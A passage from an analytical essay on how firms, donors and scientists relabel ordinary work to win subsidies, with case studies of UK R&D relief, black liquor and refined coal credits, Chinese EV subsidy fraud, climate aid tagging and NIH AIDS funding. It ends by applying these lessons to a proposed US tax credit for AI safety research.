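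Part of the fall between 2021–22 and 2022–23 may come from a change in method. The consultancy ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* explains that the 2022–23 estimate was the first to count only spending that companies incurred in that accounting period. The further fall to 6.4 per cent is more likely to be a real improvement.

Small companies account for most of the error and fraud. In 2023–24 the rate was 11.1 per cent in their scheme and 3.2 per cent in the R&D Expenditure Credit. The National Audit Office reports that the Comptroller and Auditor General qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2024–25, partly because error and fraud in research relief were still material despite the lower overall rates.

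### The checks that came in between

The government tightened the rules several times while the rate was falling. Since April 2023 some companies have had to tell HMRC in advance that they intend to claim. ICAEW (2025), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that this lets HMRC assess the risk before a claim arrives. In August 2023 HMRC also introduced the Additional Information Form, which every claimant must complete. According to Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, the form is meant to give HMRC enough technical and financial detail from the outset. BDO's *R&D tax enquiries* reports that inspectors now check 20 per cent of claims before HMRC pays them. HMRC has also taken action against agents who abused the relief for their clients.

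HMRC cites the form and the new schemes of 2024 as reasons for the lower rates. That is plausible, but nobody has separated the measures' effects. The government also changed the rates of relief during the same period, which altered how much a company could gain from a bad claim. The timing is hard to interpret too, because the form arrived after the 2022–23 tax year had ended but could still have affected companies that had not yet filed their claims for that year.

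Some of the improvement probably came from companies that stopped claiming. The UK government reports that claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by about 23 per cent, from 71,905 for 2021–22 to 55,325 for 2022–23. The figures do not show how many of the companies that stopped claiming had been making bad claims and how many had been doing real research but found the process too troublesome or risky. If many had been doing real research, the checks also reduced the research Britain wanted to encourage.

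Some evidence suggests that the rules can deny relief to honest companies. ICAEW reports that HMRC admitted in May 2025 that its guidance on advance notification had been wrong and might have led some companies to think they did not need to notify. HMRC made a temporary concession, which has since ended. A company that now misses the notification deadline can permanently lose its relief for that year, however good its research. When HMRC published the first random-enquiry results, the Chartered Institute of Taxation supported action against abuse but urged HMRC not to let it harm genuine claims.

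### Error, fraud and relabelling

The British figures do not measure relabelling directly. A software company that includes routine website maintenance in its claim has made an error if it misunderstood the rules, and has committed fraud if it knew the maintenance did not qualify. In both cases it has relabelled an ordinary cost, which a competent inspector should disallow. haskelecon mentions an extreme example from the tax lawyer Dan Neidle, who wrote about claims for research relief on footballers' wages.

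But a company that relabels a borderline project, like the InstructGPT work discussed earlier, may break no rule, and HMRC then counts no error or fraud. HMRC's total also includes mistakes unrelated to relabelling, such as Tax Adviser's example of a company that miscalculates its claim. HMRC's estimate could therefore be higher or lower than the true amount of relabelling.

In its illustrative figures for the merged scheme, HMRC assumes an error and fraud rate of 1.3 per cent for large businesses and 11 per cent for small ones. The low rate for large businesses is difficult to interpret. They may relabel less, perhaps because they do more research that clearly qualifies, but they can also afford specialist advisers who know how to describe a borderline project so that it passes an audit.

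The Chinese method avoids this problem because it can detect a cost that moves from one part of the accounts to another, whether or not an inspector would object. It works only because Chinese firms record research and the costs they disguise as research under the same heading. The Chinese figure of 24.2 per cent is an average for large firms that crossed a threshold because of a tax cut, while the British figure of 6.4 per cent is a share of all the relief that companies claimed, so the two figures do not show that Chinese firms relabel four times as much.

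### Evidence that some of the research was real

Research incentives can increase real research even when companies abuse them. In 2020 HMRC estimated that each pound spent on the R&D Expenditure Credit led to between £2.40 and £2.70 of additional research. In 2019 it had estimated between £0.60 and £1.28 for the small-company scheme. At the lower end of that range, the government would have got more research by paying for it directly. The UK government cites both estimates, which HMRC made before its random enquiries had produced any results.

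If HMRC worked from the spending that companies reported, some of the additional research in these estimates may have been ordinary costs relabelled as research. The scheme with the weaker response also had more error and fraud, but two schemes are too few to establish a connection.

Newer studies compare firms affected by a change in the tax rules with similar unaffected firms. Chen and colleagues give several examples, including a 2016 paper by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues on tax incentives and innovation, and a 2019 article by Guceri and Liu. Such comparisons are good at separating the effect of a subsidy from other changes in the economy. But researchers cannot tell from them whether firms did more research or only reported more, unless they also examine something that relabelling does not alter, such as patents or productivity.

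In Chen and colleagues' model, which draws on productivity data, a firm that doubles its real research becomes 9 per cent more productive, while relabelled costs have no such effect. An economist who treated all reported research as real would therefore underestimate the benefits of research, and Chen and colleagues think this explains why research in China has seemed to yield so little. They estimate that the programme raised the productivity of the average firm within reach of a threshold by 0.8 per cent. The 2017 summary, which used a different method, put the gain at 2.1 per cent between 2009 and 2011.

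Whether such gains justify the programme depends on how much other firms learn from the research. Chen and colleagues calculate that if other firms learn nothing, InnoCom lowers the country's welfare by 0.14 per cent, almost entirely because of what firms spend on certification and relabelling. The programme breaks even if doubling the research at every firm that does any would make each firm 6.9 per cent more productive through what it learned from the others. Earlier studies they cite put this effect at about 20 per cent. At that level InnoCom raises welfare by 0.27 per cent, even though the firms it draws in relabel about a quarter of the research they report.

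## Green subsidies: small changes made to fit the wording

The Chinese firms that reported office salaries as research changed their accounts but not their work. Other subsidies depend on a physical fact, such as what a fuel contains or how much pollution it gives off, so a recipient has to change something real to qualify. Minimal compliance means changing only as much as the wording demands. Under two American energy credits, very small changes were enough. The main problem with a Chinese subsidy for electric vehicles, by contrast, was fraud.

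### Black liquor

Kraft mills make paper pulp by cooking wood chips with chemicals to separate the cellulose fibres from the rest of the wood. This leaves a dark liquid called black liquor. The mills boil off much of the water, burn what remains to generate steam and electricity, and recover the chemicals for the next batch. They have burned black liquor for power since the 1930s, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits*.

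Congress intended its alternative fuel mixture credit for road fuel. The credit paid businesses 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel they mixed with gasoline, diesel or kerosene. Liquid fuels made from biomass counted as alternative, apart from ethanol, methanol and biodiesel. The other conditions were loose, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit*. The mixture needed only 0.1 per cent conventional fuel, and a business could claim the credit even if it burned the mixture in a furnace. The credit had no upper limit, and businesses that owed no fuel tax received it in cash.

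Pure black liquor counted as an alternative fuel but not as a mixture, so in 2009 mills that burned it began adding diesel to qualify for the credit. One gallon of diesel, which cost a few dollars, in a thousand gallons of mixture earned a credit of $499.50. A hedge fund analyst quoted in The Nation's *Pulp Nonfiction* compared this to pouring a little gasoline into the toilet and collecting fifty cents a gallon with every flush.

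The payments were soon very large. International Paper received $71 million for a single month, according to *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills*, from the Canadian think tank IISD. Congress's tax analysts had projected a cost of $61 million, which the Sun Journal describes as an annual figure and The Nation as the cost of a three-month extension. Businesses claimed more than $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2009, most of it for black liquor, according to a later report by the same analysts quoted by the trade blog Dead Tree Edition (2009). Natural Resources Canada's *Selective Cuttings* (2013) puts the 2009 payments to 21 listed companies at $6.5 billion, and the total at around $9 billion including an estimate for private companies. That total is almost 150 times the original projection if the $61 million covered a year, or about 37 times if it covered only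 three months.

In the industry's defence, the consultancy ResourceWise pointed out that the added diesel was a negligible amount of fossil fuel, and that some mills had only switched to it from another fuel. It also mentioned a mill in Maine that learned of the credit and replaced some of the oil it burned elsewhere with recycled vegetable oil. Congress might have wanted this kind of change, but the example covers only one mill. Dead Tree Edition noticed that some companies' figures suggested a less welcome response, with mills getting more black liquor than usual out of the wood they pulped. Kevin Mason, an industry analyst quoted by IISD, called the subsidy perverse because it paid mills for what they had always done, though he admitted that most of the evidence on how it distorted the market was anecdotal.

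The Senate Finance Committee document contains a proposal to exclude fuels made in the production of paper or pulp, but black liquor qualified until the credit expired on 31 December 2009. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, did not object to the mills' reading of the law. In *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010), its lawyers considered the narrower question of whether the mills could claim for the whole volume of the liquor. Concentrated black liquor is about 40 per cent water, and the inorganic chemicals in it absorb energy in the boiler. The lawyers decided that the mills could claim for all of it, because black liquor taken as a whole was a liquid fuel derived from biomass, so about 20 cents of every 50-cent payment was for water.

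A second credit gave producers $1.01 a gallon for cellulosic biofuel, fuel made from woody or fibrous plant matter. Black liquor met that definition too. In 2010 Congress excluded it from this credit in a law that accompanied the health care reform. Printing Impressions' *Paper Companies May Lose 'Black Liquor' Credit* reported an estimate that such an exclusion could save $24 billion over ten years and help pay for the reform.

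The exclusion covered only fuel sold or used after 2009, so a mill could still return the first credit for its 2009 black liquor and claim the second. The second credit was worth twice as much per gallon, but it was taxable and the company could only set it against its tax bill. In the IRS memorandum *Cellulosic Biofuel Claims*, Wilson (2010) ruled that a mill could also use the second credit for the months before it began adding diesel, when it had changed nothing about its fuel. Dead Tree Edition (2011) counted $1.1 billion of these credits at a dozen listed companies.

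Crude tall oil, a by-product of pulping like black liquor, also fitted the definition. A 2010 bill would have barred it from the cellulosic credit, and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that this alone would raise about $1.85 billion by 2020.

### Refined coal

Unlike the mixture credit, which had almost no environmental standard, the refined coal credit had a demanding one. Companies still collected billions of dollars from it without meeting that standard in ordinary use.

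Refined coal is coal treated to pollute less when a power plant burns it. *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, a paper by two economists at the research institute Resources for the Future (Prest and Krupnick 2019), traces the history of the tax credit for it. The original 2004 law required refined coal to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides and of either sulphur dioxide or mercury by 20 per cent each. It also required the treatment to raise the coal's market value by at least half. Hardly anyone claimed the credit, because a refiner had to find a power plant willing to pay that much more. In 2008 Congress dropped the market test and raised the required cut in sulphur dioxide or mercury to 40 per cent. This made the environmental standard stricter on paper, but refiners no longer had to find a customer who believed the product was better.

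Claims for the refined coal tax credit grew from $9 million for 2010 to $1.6 billion for 2019, and reached about $8.9 billion in all, according to GAO's *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors. The refiner simply sprays the coal with additives, often calcium bromide and cement kiln dust, on its way to the boiler, usually at the power plant. The bromide changes the mercury in the coal into a form that pollution controls can trap. A facility costs $4 million to $6 million to build. At about $7 a ton, one that treated 2 million tons a year would earn $14 million a year in credits for up to ten years.

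Refiners typically bought coal from the power plant at cost, treated it and sold it back for 75 cents to $2 a ton less, so they were paying the plant to take the product. Under the earlier 2004 rule, the plant would have had to pay a 50 per cent premium for the treated coal.

A producer could prove the emission cuts by measuring them at a working power plant or by burning samples in a small test boiler. Most chose the small boiler. Project Finance NewsWire's *Refined coal credits draw fire* reports that a facility at the University of North Dakota did most of the testing. Staff there told GAO that their tests were typically 10,000 to more than 100,000 times smaller in scale than a working power plant. Scientists at a government energy laboratory said that the effect on mercury was poorly understood once the difference in scale exceeded a factor of ten. The producer also specified how to treat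 and burn the coal in the test, and the facility did not check that these conditions matched those at the power plant.

Producers had a reasonable argument for using controlled tests. So many things vary at a full-sized plant that it is hard to attribute a change in emissions to the coal. But such tests show what refined coal can do under chosen conditions, which may differ from what the plant releases into the air people breathe. The IRS was poorly placed to judge the difference, because its lawyers did not always have an engineer to help them with requests for advance rulings and largely had to accept what producers told them. After the first test, producers had to check emissions every six months, but they could assume that the cuts had continued as long as the coal's sulphur and mercury content stayed within 10 per cent of the original level.

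Prest and Krupnick compared the tests with emissions at power plants. They combined records of the fuel each boiler burned with readings from the chimney monitors that plants must keep. The data covered 639 boilers from 2016 to 2018 and more than 90 per cent of the coal used for American electricity. They estimated how much each kind of coal emitted per unit of energy, allowing for pollution controls and for fixed differences between boilers. They repeated this for 78 boilers that had burned both refined and ordinary coal, so that they could compare the two fuels in the same boiler. The table gives their estimates for boilers with the relevant pollution controls.

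| Pollutant | Cut required | Estimated cut, all boilers | Estimated cut, boilers that burned both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 20% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40% (or mercury) | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Mercury | 40% (or sulphur dioxide) | 24.1% | 28.2% |

The estimate for nitrogen oxides in the last column is too imprecise to rule out a cut of 20 per cent. But the law required two cuts together, and Prest and Krupnick could reject, at the 95 per cent level, that refined coal achieved both on average. Mercury emissions fell by only about 3 per cent in boilers without mercury controls, as would be expected if the bromide works by helping those controls. At one plant that switched to refined coal in November 2016, the nitrogen oxide emission rate rose by 10 per cent and the mercury rate by nearly 60 per cent, with no other change that would explain the increases.

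This does not prove that anyone broke the law. IRS rules require comparing emissions under the same operating conditions, except for changes directly attributable to the refined coal, and a plant might run its boiler differently for other reasons. Prest and Krupnick looked for such differences and found none that mattered, but acknowledged that their evidence might not be enough to deny a claim. In Resources for the Future's *Audit of US Coal Tax Credit Set to Expire in 2021* (2021), they suggest that companies may have technically complied through the laboratory tests while violating the spirit of the law.

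*How Clean is “Refined Coal”?* (2020), the journal version of the study, calculates that the subsidy cost more than seven times what its benefits were worth and increased carbon dioxide emissions. A likely reason for the increase is that the refiners' discount made coal cheaper to burn. The treatment could also pollute water. Bromide, which can form carcinogenic compounds in drinking water, fell by 75 per cent in rivers and lakes near one Duke Energy plant after the refining stopped.

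The first version of the study prompted three senators to write to the IRS, according to Resources, the institute's magazine. The senators then asked GAO to investigate. In December 2021 GAO reported that none of the four agencies involved had ever reviewed whether the credit achieved its purpose. The Treasury had no plans to do so, partly because it does not usually spend resources on credits that Congress may not extend. The IRS had picked 26 tax returns for possible audit since 2010, and some of the resulting audits examined whether the small tests matched results at full scale. GAO recommended a joint review only if Congress extended the credit, which was due to expire about two weeks later, on 31 December 2021.

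### Electric vehicles in China

In 2015 China spent about $4.5 billion on subsidies for electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles. The following January, four government bodies began a joint fraud investigation, according to Caixin Global's *China Pulls Plug on Electric Vehicle Fraud* (2017). They examined 90 manufacturers.

In September 2016 China's finance ministry named five of the companies, mostly bus makers. China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* (2017) reports that the five had obtained 1.01 billion yuan ($146 million), or about 285,000 yuan a vehicle, for 3,547 vehicles that they claimed to have sold but had either not finished or not sold. Suzhou Gemsea, which received the heaviest penalty, had forged documents for 1,131 vehicles and collected 261.6 million yuan, according to BloombergQuint (2016). The ministry took away its production licence and made it repay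 its subsidies for the year. The other four had to return the money and pay a fine equal to half that amount.

The ministry called the five "typical examples", which suggested there were more, according to the Associated Press' *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* (2016). Seven other firms faced sanctions early in 2017. By March the government had recovered 2.3 billion yuan and was overhauling the subsidy, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (2017). The same article puts the amount taken by the first five manufacturers at 489.4 million yuan, but the other reports, including Caixin's own a month earlier, give just over 1 billion.

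Gemsea lied about having finished buses. A clearer subsidy rule would not have stopped it, because everyone already knew what a finished bus was. An inspector could check the claim by looking for the vehicle, and the government could demand the money back. An American paper mill could not have been made to repay its subsidy in the same way, because it had told the truth about its fuel.

Some of the Chinese cases were less clear-cut. Fortune (2016) reports that the ministry also penalised two companies for using substandard batteries. One of them, Lifan, had received 114 million yuan for 2,395 vehicles with problems. These vehicles existed, and whether they qualified for the subsidy depended on a technical specification, which was definite enough for officials to enforce.

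### A cheap step across the line

In both American cases, Congress paid for something easy to check instead of what it wanted, which was cleaner fuel in vehicles and cleaner air around power plants. It paid for a mixture with a little diesel in it and for a result in a test boiler. Each definition narrowly excluded what a large industry was already doing. Mills had burned black liquor for some seventy years, and power plants were burning hundreds of millions of tons of ordinary coal. Qualifying cost them very little, and the subsidy then covered the whole volume, not just the part that had changed.

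A credit for AI safety research could have the same three features. In the hypothetical example given earlier, a company added a $50,000 safety test to a $20 million project and claimed the credit for the whole project. The test is 0.25 per cent of the project, a larger share than the diesel in the black liquor.

A baseline rule would not necessarily have helped. If Congress had paid only for increases in alternative fuel *mixtures*, the mills' baseline would have been zero and every gallon would have counted as new. The baseline would have excluded black liquor only if it included all the alternative fuel a mill already burned, mixed or not. The equivalent for a safety credit would be a record of the research a company was doing before the credit began, whatever the company called it.

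Outsiders uncovered the two American cases in different ways. Listed paper companies had to tell their shareholders about the money, so journalists and members of Congress knew about it within months. The refined coal payments were less conspicuous, and whether the fuel cut emissions enough was a technical question. Prest and Krupnick could answer it because plants already had chimney monitors for other environmental rules, and because the government began to record refined coal as a separate fuel in 2016, eight years after Congress relaxed the conditions. Before then, nobody outside the industry could have matched the fuel to emissions nationally. By the time the measurements exposed the shortfall, it was too late to save most of the money.

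### Evidence of real effects

Even the refined coal credit reduced some pollution. The estimated cuts in nitrogen oxides and mercury at plants with controls are statistically different from zero, and the mercury cut is more than half of what the law required. But these cuts cost far more than they were worth.

China's vehicle subsidies are a more encouraging case, despite the fraud. Fortune reports that sales of electric and plug-in vehicles more than quadrupled in 2015, to 331,000. The 3,547 phantom vehicles in the ministry's first list equal about 1 per cent of those sales. The fraud was a larger share of the money, because buses earned large subsidies. The 2.3 billion yuan that the government recovered would be about 7 per cent of the 2015 budget if all of it came from that year. These figures cover only the fraud that investigators found, but undiscovered fraud would have had to be many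 times larger to account for most of the growth.

The sales figures do not show how many people would have bought an electric vehicle without the subsidy. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar buyers or cities that received smaller subsidies. Still, most of the money was paid only if a manufacturer built a vehicle, which is a much bigger step than adding a little diesel. A payment for each kilowatt-hour of wind power has the same advantage, because the owner needs a working turbine and a meter records its output. The payment can still be poor value if developers would have built the turbine anyway.

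That last problem may be common. A National Academies review of American energy tax subsidies found that they did little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions for their cost, or even increased them. The Treasury estimated that cost at $48 billion for 2011 and 2012 together. The review covered tax breaks for oil and gas as well as green ones, so its overall finding does not show how well subsidies for wind or electric cars work.

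## Earmarked budgets: funders and scientists who redescribe projects

An earmarked budget is money that a government or agency reserves for one topic. The funder spends it project by project and later reports how much went to the topic. AI safety research grants work in much the same way. When a company interprets the definition in a tax credit too broadly, the tax authority has a reason to object because it loses revenue. But a funder that has promised to spend a certain amount on a topic may welcome a broad interpretation, because it brings the funder closer to its target without any change in the work.

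### Climate aid and the Rio markers

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut their emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Most of them track this money with the Rio markers, a set of tags that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, introduced in 1998. As Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) explain in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, a donor gives each of its aid projects a 2 if the climate is the principal objective, a 1 if it is a significant objective, and a 0 if it is neither. In theory, the donor would not have funded a project scored 2 without the climate objective. A project scored 1 has another main purpose, but the donor has designed or adjusted it to also help with the climate.

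The whole cost of a project counts towards the tag, even if only one component relates to the climate. Most donors scale down the amounts for score-1 projects when they report to the United Nations, but each chooses its own percentage, from 0 to 100.

No outsider routinely checks the scores. The OECD has acknowledged that it can review them in depth only occasionally and that their quality depends on the donors' own checks. The OECD designed the markers to show how far donors considered environmental aims in their aid. Governments now also use them as evidence that they are keeping a financial promise, which gives them a reason to score generously.

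### Rereading the project descriptions

Donors publish a title and usually a short description of each project, which researchers can compare with the tags. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*, searched 636,962 aid activities by 21 donors for climate-related keywords and checked the matches by hand. They also reread the tagged projects that their keywords had missed. Weikmans and colleagues read the title and description of every project that donors had tagged for adaptation in 2012, without using keywords.

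| | Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 1995–2008 | Weikmans and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged projects | 10,414 | 5,200 |
| Related to the climate (2012: to adaptation) | 4,321 (41%) | 1,317 (25%) |
| Not related | 3,226 (31%) | 3,444 (66%) |
| Too little information | 2,867 (28%) | 439 (8%) |

The earlier list of tagged projects included a study of elephant calls, a "love movie festival" and a Belgian project on the monetary climate in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The 2012 list included the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Donors claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid that year. Weikmans and colleagues could confirm $2.35 billion of it, and thought donors had overstated eight of the ten most expensive projects.

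Many of the errors look like confusion. In the years that Michaelowa and Michaelowa studied, the climate marker covered only mitigation (limiting greenhouse gases), but the OECD's explanation of the scores mentioned adaptation by mistake. The table counts adaptation projects as correctly tagged. If only mitigation projects are counted, just 27 per cent of the tags were right. Donors also failed to tag more than half of the projects that did concern mitigation, which a government trying to inflate its figures would surely have tagged first. Weikmans and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the projects they rejected were environmental projects of some other kind, and another 14 per cent concerned mitigation.

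Michaelowa and Michaelowa also tested whether politics played a part by comparing each donor's unjustified tags with conditions in its own country. These tags were more common where green parties held more seats in parliament, and less common under left-wing governments, which may have preferred to fund real climate projects. In one version of the analysis, an extra percentage point of green seats went with a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects with unjustified tags. In another, the rise was only 0.02 points. Only about 0.5 per cent of all aid projects had such tags, so the larger rise means a fifth more of them. The published article, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011), also concludes that voters' environmental preferences and the government's ideology influenced the tags. The models in the 2010 version explained at most 15 per cent of the variation, so carelessness could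 account for much of the rest.

Short descriptions can also make an honest donor appear to overstate its climate spending, since a summary may leave out a project's climate component. To test how much this matters, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, trained a text classifier on 4,757 of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues had coded, so that it would apply the same standard. They then ran it on a small set of other projects that experts for the charity CARE had re-evaluated using detailed project information. The classifier flagged 54 per cent as overstated, compared with 22 per cent flagged by the experts.

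Borst and colleagues also ran the classifier on 46,280 projects that the five largest donors had tagged between 2010 and 2019, and it flagged 75 per cent. To estimate what experts would have said about the same projects, they multiplied this by a correction factor:

0.426 × 75.4% ≈ 32%

The factor is the probability that the experts flag a project the classifier has flagged, divided by the probability that the classifier flags a project the experts have flagged. CARE's sample had only 117 projects, so the result could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 48 per cent. The error could be larger if those projects were unlike the rest.

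A third is still a lot of overstated aid, but it is less than half of what the descriptions alone suggest. Weikmans and colleagues can cite the OECD's rule that a project's documentation must state the adaptation objective explicitly, but that documentation may be much longer than the published description. Half of Japan's descriptions were 78 characters or shorter, about a dozen words.

The classifier performed worst on projects with mixed purposes. It recognised 88 per cent of the projects that human coders had scored 2, but only 56 per cent of those they had scored 1. Dual-use research would probably cause a similar problem.

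### Chocolate shops and a coal plant

In 2023, reporters from Reuters and from Big Local News, a journalism programme at Stanford University, went beyond the descriptions by questioning 27 governments and speaking to people involved in the projects. Reuters' *Nations who pledged to fight climate change are sending money* covers about a tenth of the more than 40,000 contributions, worth $182 billion, that governments reported to the United Nations for 2015 to 2020.

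The reporters found that at least $3 billion had gone to programmes with little or no connection to the climate. The overall share can't be calculated, because governments described more than $65 billion too vaguely to tell what it paid for. At least another $500 million was for projects that were later cancelled without any money being paid. None of this broke a rule, since the pledge came with no official guidelines on what counts as climate finance.

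Italy counted a $4.7 million investment in a chocolate company that was opening shops in Asia as climate finance. Its environment ministry said that the project had a climate component but would not say what it was. Other governments could cite actual features of their projects. The United States counted a $19.5 million loan for a hotel in Haiti because the plans included stormwater controls and hurricane protection, though the developer's chairman said that floods and rising seas do not threaten the hotel's hillside site. Japan counted at least $2.4 billion in loans for a coal-fired power plant in Bangladesh because the plant burns less coal than older designs. The plant will emit 6.8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 per cent less than a typical plant of its size.

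Gaia Larsen of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation that tracks climate finance, told Reuters that governments which claim borderline projects are often not trying to mislead anyone. Negotiators for wealthy countries argued that stricter rules could restrict funding and limit poorer countries' freedom to choose their own approach. The poorer countries disagree among themselves. Ghana would reject any definition of climate finance that excluded natural gas, while officials from small island states want to exclude all fossil fuels. Reuters also counted tens of billions of dollars that did match the stated climate goals.

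### When the label spreads faster than the work

A wrong label inflates the climate aid total in a single year, and if donors apply the label more widely each year, climate aid also appears to grow. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of direct government-to-government aid with a climate tag has risen from 7 to 27 per cent since 2009. Almost all of the growth was in projects scored 1. Spending on projects scored 2, which in theory exist only because of their climate objective, grew no faster than aid as a whole.

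Some of the increase in reported climate aid comes from better bookkeeping, which makes current figures more accurate but exaggerates growth. Donors had not screened $37.4 billion of aid for climate relevance in 2009, compared with $4 billion in 2021. The unscreened aid included a project for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda", which plainly deserved a climate tag. Development Initiatives estimates that climate aid grew about fivefold between 2009 and 2022 according to the official tags, but slightly less than threefold if the unscreened aid contained the same proportion of climate projects as the rest.

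Development Initiatives trained a model to predict which British projects the foreign ministry would have tagged as climate aid in 2022, then applied it to earlier years. By the 2022 standard, British climate aid had grown by 7 per cent since 2016, compared with 34 per cent in the official figures. Even 7 per cent may be too high, because if officials had begun to mention the climate more often when describing similar work, the model would count this as growth.

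Australia's total aid budget gives a simpler check. Wood and Leng point out in *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* that reported climate aid has risen since 2018 while total aid has not. Australia could have moved money to climate from other purposes, but the share of projects it claimed were related to adaptation rose very quickly from 2019. Their Devpolicy blog post on the same research, *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid*, adds that nearly all of this increase came from projects with adaptation as a significant objective, and that nobody audits the reports.

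The clearest sign of relabelling would be a project that gets the tag after it has started. Development Initiatives cites research by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that found such projects.

### The reservation for AIDS research

For some 25 years, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the American government's medical research, reserved about a tenth of its budget for AIDS. *Less funding for AIDS*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, explains that NIH and Congress agreed on this share in the early 1990s, when most patients died within a year or so of diagnosis. By 2015 the share came to $3 billion a year.

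When a topic gets a fixed share of a budget, its funding rises and falls with the whole budget. If NIH's budget grew by $1 billion, the agency had to find another $100 million of AIDS research, however many good proposals it had received. Counting research on the border of the subject would have been an easy way to meet that requirement, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, and NIH has not admitted to it.

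In 2014 a working group gave NIH's director, Francis Collins, a list of priorities for HIV/AIDS research over the next three to five years, according to COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014). NIH published its own list in August 2015. That list began with ways to prevent new infections, such as vaccines, and with safer and simpler treatments, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research*. Research not directly related to HIV ranked lower.

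NIH's Office of AIDS Research then compared the list with grants due for renewal in the 2016 financial year. It rated 242 of 832 grants to outside researchers (29 per cent) as low priority, although press coverage gave the share as about 20 per cent.

Neither figure measures how often researchers relabelled their work. A grant could be low priority because it had little to do with AIDS, or because it dealt with a part of AIDS research that mattered less in 2015 than in 1995. Some researchers may have described basic work on the immune system honestly, under rules that allowed it. Treatment Action Group argued in *Countering threats to AIDS research at NIH* that the reservation had supported the foundational science from which many treatments came. If so, some loosely related grants may have been good value.

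According to NIH's *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, a set of slides from September 2015, low-priority projects would lose their AIDS money when they came up for renewal, and the money would go into a common pool for more relevant research. The office would also read NIH's draft calls for proposals and require every new or renewed project to match the priorities. Low-priority projects would be ineligible only for AIDS money, so a good one could presumably apply to another part of NIH under a different description.

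Congress dropped the annual budget language that had set the 10 per cent share. In December 2015 NIH announced that it would no longer support a fixed share and would redirect $65 million of that year's AIDS grants, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. The $65 million was about 2 per cent of the AIDS budget. Collins had argued that no other disease had a guaranteed share of NIH's money.

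### Moving a scientist or moving a description

The aid studies and the AIDS review concern what funders count, but scientists also choose how to describe their work. For *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006), the sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed physicists in Germany and Australia, who told her how they adapted their research and proposals to the money available. These interviews can show what scientists do to win grants, but not how often they do it.

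Changing the research itself is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond when the agency invites proposals on a particular topic. He concluded that scientists need a substantial amount of expected funding to move even to a slightly different topic. He thought targeted grants could still be worthwhile, since they may attract productive scientists whose work more than makes up for the extra cost.

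Myers's result suggests why redescription is tempting, although he did not measure it. Suppose a scientist has a one-in-five chance of winning a $1 million grant on a new topic, so that applying is worth $200,000 on average. She will not change topics if doing so would cost her $300,000 in equipment and lost time, but redescribing her existing project to fit the grant might take only $5,000 worth of her time. Even if reviewers detected 19 out of 20 such proposals, and the remaining one had the usual one-in-five chance, applying would be worth $10,000 on average, twice what it cost her. Strict review would save the funder money but would not stop these applications, and reviewers would have to read all of them.

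The Chinese tax data fit this reasoning, since the firms with the fewest good research opportunities relabelled the most. Scientists already close to the new topic, by contrast, can change direction easily and have less need to pretend, so an earmark may change their actual research more. It may also pay them for work they were about to do anyway.

### What expert reviewers can see

A donor that tags its own projects can justify a tag with one plausible sentence, while a specialist who reads the full plan can check whether the methods, staff and budget match that sentence. For example, Japan counted its loan for a new terminal at an Egyptian airport as climate finance, and the project documents call the building an "Eco Airport". Reuters found that the plans set aside at least $28 million for construction with features such as solar panels and efficient air conditioning, and another $40 million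 for costs unrelated to the climate, including roads and a car park. A single tag for the whole project hides this split, but anyone who reads the budget can see it.

Reviewers who read the full documents can also clear a project that looks suspicious, as CARE's experts did for many that the classifier flagged. This matters for technical research, where a one-paragraph summary may leave out the part that justifies the label.

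But experts tend to answer only the question a funder asks them. The 242 low-priority AIDS grants had already been through NIH's peer review, in which panels of scientists mainly judge a proposal's quality. NIH learned that the grants were only weakly connected to current priorities when it asked about this separately. A panel also cannot easily tell whether a laboratory would have done the same work without the earmark.

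## Why capability work can fit the definition of AI safety research

The United States has no tax credit for AI safety research, but campaigners and law professors have proposed one. Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began pressing Republicans in Congress in March 2025 to add its version to that year's budget package. A tax adviser at an AI company would read such a proposal to see how much of the company's existing work it covers.

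### A credit with eight headings

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, on the group's website, explains the plan in more detail. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult the agencies responsible for technical standards and consumer protection. ARI recommends that the credit expire after ten years.

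Haykel calls the choice of qualifying research "expansive". The table pairs his wording for each of the eight areas with a hypothetical example of capability or product work that an adviser might claim under that area.

| Area | Haykel's wording | Ordinary work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
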